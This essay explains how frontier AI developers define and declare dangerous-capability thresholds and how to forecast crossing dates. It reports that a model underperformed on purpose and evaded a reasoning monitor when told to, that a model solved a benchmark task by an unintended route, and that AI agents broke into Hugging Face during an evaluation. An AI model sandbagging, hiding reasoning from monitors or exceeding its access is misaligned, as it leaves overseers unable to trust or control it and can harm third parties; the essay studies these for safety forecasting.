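OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of capability, each with a High and a Critical level: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model is High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can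 plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A CB-1 model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. A CB-2 model can replace the few hundred leading specialists whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons.

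A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. The doubling is one of the few numerical criteria in these definitions.

The thresholds also change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026) from August lists updated thresholds for AI research and new weapons. A forecast of when a model will cross "Anthropic's threshold" has to specify the version.

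### The crossings declared so far

| Date | Developer | Level | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Help with known biological or chemical weapons | Precaution, for Claude Opus 4 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | High, biology and chemistry | Precaution, for ChatGPT agent |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | High, cybersecurity | First model treated as High |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Critical, cybersecurity | GPT-6 Astra judged to meet the level |

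Only the last entry is a firm finding that a model met the definition. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra had crossed that threshold.

The evidence was strong but uneven. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), experts asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and gave it no ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some protections, and it adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours. But Irregular, an outside security laboratory, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In its tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges but none of the seven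 hardest, while its predecessor solved 34 in total. Under a stricter reading of "many hardened systems", the crossing would come later.

OpenAI also rated Astra High in biology, but not Critical, and placed it below High in AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported CB-1 capabilities and judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2.

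### A crossing in dispute

Experts disagree about whether Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for AI research. The threshold is crossed if AI can replace all of the company's researchers or if the rate of progress doubles. The first condition probably hasn't been met. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but did not rule it out. The disagreement is about whether the rate of progress has doubled.

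In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version said the true factor was plausibly above 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed what METR calls the early warning threshold.

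METR's later estimate, which covers progress since October 2025, was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold, and notes that the company said in its own stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, likewise objects to Anthropic's decision not to declare a crossing when it released Mythos 5.2 in November. Given the interval from 1.5 to 2.8, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is roughly one half, which doesn't clearly support either side. Even with a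 numerical threshold and unusual access to the company's data, METR could not date the crossing to within several months.

### Did anyone predict these crossings?

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that AI systems would "soon have the capability to create meaningful risk of severe harm", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). In June it said its models were approaching the High level in biology, and the following month it treated one as High. These warnings were right about the direction but included no probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration.

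OpenAI was less prepared for the Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the April 2025 framework did not yet specify how the company would respond to Critical capabilities. Sixteen months later, OpenAI concluded overnight, from a few days of test results, that Astra might have such capabilities.

The dated forecasts were for milestones other than the threshold itself. OpenAI declared its Critical crossing three months before Pimpale and colleagues' central date for a 90% score on the hacking test Cybench, but a high score on Cybench is a much easier standard to meet. *AI 2027*, a dated scenario published in 2025, included a similar speed-up of AI research, and Mowshowitz puts METR's estimate several months ahead of the scenario. Both comparisons suggest that forecasters underestimated the pace of progress, but two cases are too few to correct future forecasts.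 Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses.

### A small chance with every new model

The simplest calculation gives every new frontier model the same chance of exceeding the level. If that chance is 2% and the models are independent, the probability that at least one of 30 models crosses is

1 − 0.98³⁰ = 45%.

Models resemble one another, so 30 of them may be equivalent to only about 10 independent ones. The probability that at least one crosses the threshold is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. This discount is plausible, because the shared-luck model from the section on maxima, with a correlation of 0.5 between models, gives an exact answer of about 22% for 30 models.

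The result depends just as much on the 2% chance per model. With 30 independent models, a 1% chance per model gives a 26% chance of at least one crossing, and a 4% chance per model gives 71%. The historical record hardly narrows the chance per model, because 30 models without a crossing are compatible with any value up to nearly 10%.

A constant chance is also unrealistic when the frontier is rising. A level far out of reach for this year's models may be routine for next year's, and the crossing date then depends mainly on how fast the frontier rises.

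### How far away is a month-long task?

Suppose that the dangerous level is a time horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 was 27 hours. The distance between them is

log₂(167/27) = 2.6 doublings.

At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the crossing comes in 9.5 months, around September 2027. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it comes in 18 months, in mid-2028.

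Individual models scatter around the trend. A model half a doubling above the line has a horizon 41% longer than expected, and it reaches the level 1.8 months early at the faster pace. The table compares this with other sources of uncertainty, each starting from the forecast of 9.5 months:

| Change in the assumptions | Effect on the crossing date |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months instead of 3.6 | 9 months later |
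| Dangerous level at 334 hours instead of 167 | 3.6 months later |
| True starting horizon of 54 hours instead of 27 | 3.6 months earlier |
| One model half a doubling above the trend | 1.8 months earlier |

The pace is the largest uncertainty here, but errors in the starting point can be nearly as large when tests are close to saturated. For example, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an upper 95% bound of 60 hours. That gap is 2.3 doublings, or more than eight months at the current pace.

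An outlier would shift the crossing date more if progress were slower. The shift equals the outlier's size in doublings multiplied by the doubling time, so if horizons doubled only every four years, an outlier of half a doubling would shift the date by two years.

If gains are heavy-tailed, a single record is more likely to cover the whole distance to a threshold. Records on Epoch AI's index have come about every 52 days, and at that rate the average record adds just under half a doubling. If gains vary as widely as Erdil and Sevilla found on other benchmarks, the median record adds only about a quarter of a doubling, and a jump of 2.6 doublings, ten times the median, should happen about once in 60 records. Five or six records would arrive in 9.5 months, so there is roughly a 9% chance that one of them covers all 2.6 doublings. This estimate is rough because it combines data from different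 tests, but the chance is too large to ignore if crossing the threshold would be a catastrophe.

A trend is little help in predicting when a model will gain a dangerous ability that depends on one missing skill. The model might improve steadily at biology questions for years and then learn the last step that makes a weapon feasible.

### Why the true frontier is ahead of the observed one

The public sees only released models. METR's observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, 47 days before it published them. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a delay of that length means the frontier inside the companies is about a third higher than the public one.

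Tests may also miss some of what a model can do. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on capability, because better prompting, further training or longer runs could reveal more. How refusals are scored can alone determine whether a model crosses a threshold. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge with an 80% threshold, Astra scored 63% on its answers as given and 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct.

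A model could hide its ability. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. Astra did this on request, so the experiment doesn't show that it tends to do so unprompted, but OpenAI concluded that it would probably not catch such behaviour reliably.

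A model's practical ability can keep growing after release as users build better tools around it. Users also make far more attempts than testers do, so they can find an attack that works too rarely to show up in a test.

Test scores can also overstate a model's capability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but on one task it failed to exploit the intended flaw, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. Test scores are a reliable lower bound on capability only if the tasks are new to the model and the score isn't a maximum reached by luck.

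### From a test score to real harm

A model can pass every test for a capability without making an attack feasible. OpenAI based its High rating in biology on text-based tests about laboratory problems, and it says that studies in real laboratories might change its conclusion.

In an exercise that Mowshowitz quotes from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model saved experts a great deal of time, but their plans would probably not have worked. Teams had 16 hours to complete a demanding biological design task with the model's help. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without it. Graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. However, no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

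AI models can also cause harm before any model officially crosses a threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. A group of less capable agents can evidently do serious damage if they have enough time and access.

### When tests can no longer rule a capability out

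A low score on a hard test is evidence that a model lacks an ability. Once models score near the top, the test no longer provides that evidence, though a high score doesn't prove that they are dangerous. OpenAI has retired both tests it used for the High level in cybersecurity because models saturated them, and it thinks two of its four tests for High in biology may be saturated too.

Replacing saturated tasks is slow. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work, and the next models may saturate the new tasks before they are ready.

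Developers then rely more on judgement. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the relevant tests in early 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff and concluded from their answers that the model could not replace a junior researcher. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire and an interview, and ran only a few tests itself. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2 but complained that nobody had said what result would have counted as a crossing.

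Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed a model to keep the lighter safeguards only if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Under a precautionary rule like this, the declared date is when the company could no longer show a safe distance from the threshold, which may be earlier than when the model actually crossed it. A forecaster who fits a trend to these dates would partly be predicting when tests can no longer show that distance.

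One response is to require developers to show that training is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Developers would still need evidence about what the model can do.

### Acting on the upper tail or on calibrated quantiles

Some people would prepare as soon as an early crossing is plausible, even if it is unlikely. Their best argument is that a late warning costs far more than an early one. Suppose that each month of having safeguards ready too early costs c, and each month of being too late costs k. The cheapest plan is to be ready by the date at which the probability of a crossing reaches

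c/(c + k).

If having safeguards a month late is nine times as bad as having them a month early, they should be ready by the 10th percentile of the crossing date. The median forecast would be much too late. This percentile comes from minimising the pinball loss, which Zhang and colleagues used for scores and which is applied here to dates. Sarma and colleagues similarly note that defence planners prepare for a plausible and serious attack without first agreeing on its probability.

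Acting causes some delay and expense, but both are limited. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run after the Hugging Face break-in and the first evidence about Astra. It also estimates that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. A major attack on a financial system or a power grid could cost much more.

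Others would act only on quantiles that forecasters have shown they can estimate. Their best argument is that extreme estimates rest on too few data. If acting a month late does 99 times as much harm as acting a month early, the formula gives the 1st percentile, which depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the tail. Experience can't correct a bad assumption either. With four declared crossings, there is a 66% chance that none comes before its forecast date if the dates are true 10th percentiles, and a 96% chance if they are true 1st percentiles, so four successes would hardly distinguish the two. People who want a pause, or want to avoid one, can therefore choose a tail assumption that supports their position.

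False alarms also have downsides that the formula leaves out. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including cyber defense. Anthropic's original policy included a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared safety standards, which would weaken this objection if competitors followed them.

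The objection about data is a good reason to doubt a precise estimate of the 1st percentile, but it does not justify waiting. Monitoring is worth paying for across a wide range of probabilities, so a planner can begin it without an accurate estimate of the tail. A long pause needs better evidence because it costs more and may allow a less careful developer to take the lead.

A developer can also set a trigger below the dangerous level, where there are more data and the tests still work. If safeguards take six months to build and horizons double every 3.6 months, the trigger should be 1.7 doublings lower, or about 53 hours for a dangerous level of 167 hours. If progress speeds up, the margin has to grow. With a doubling time of two months, the same trigger would give just over three months' notice.
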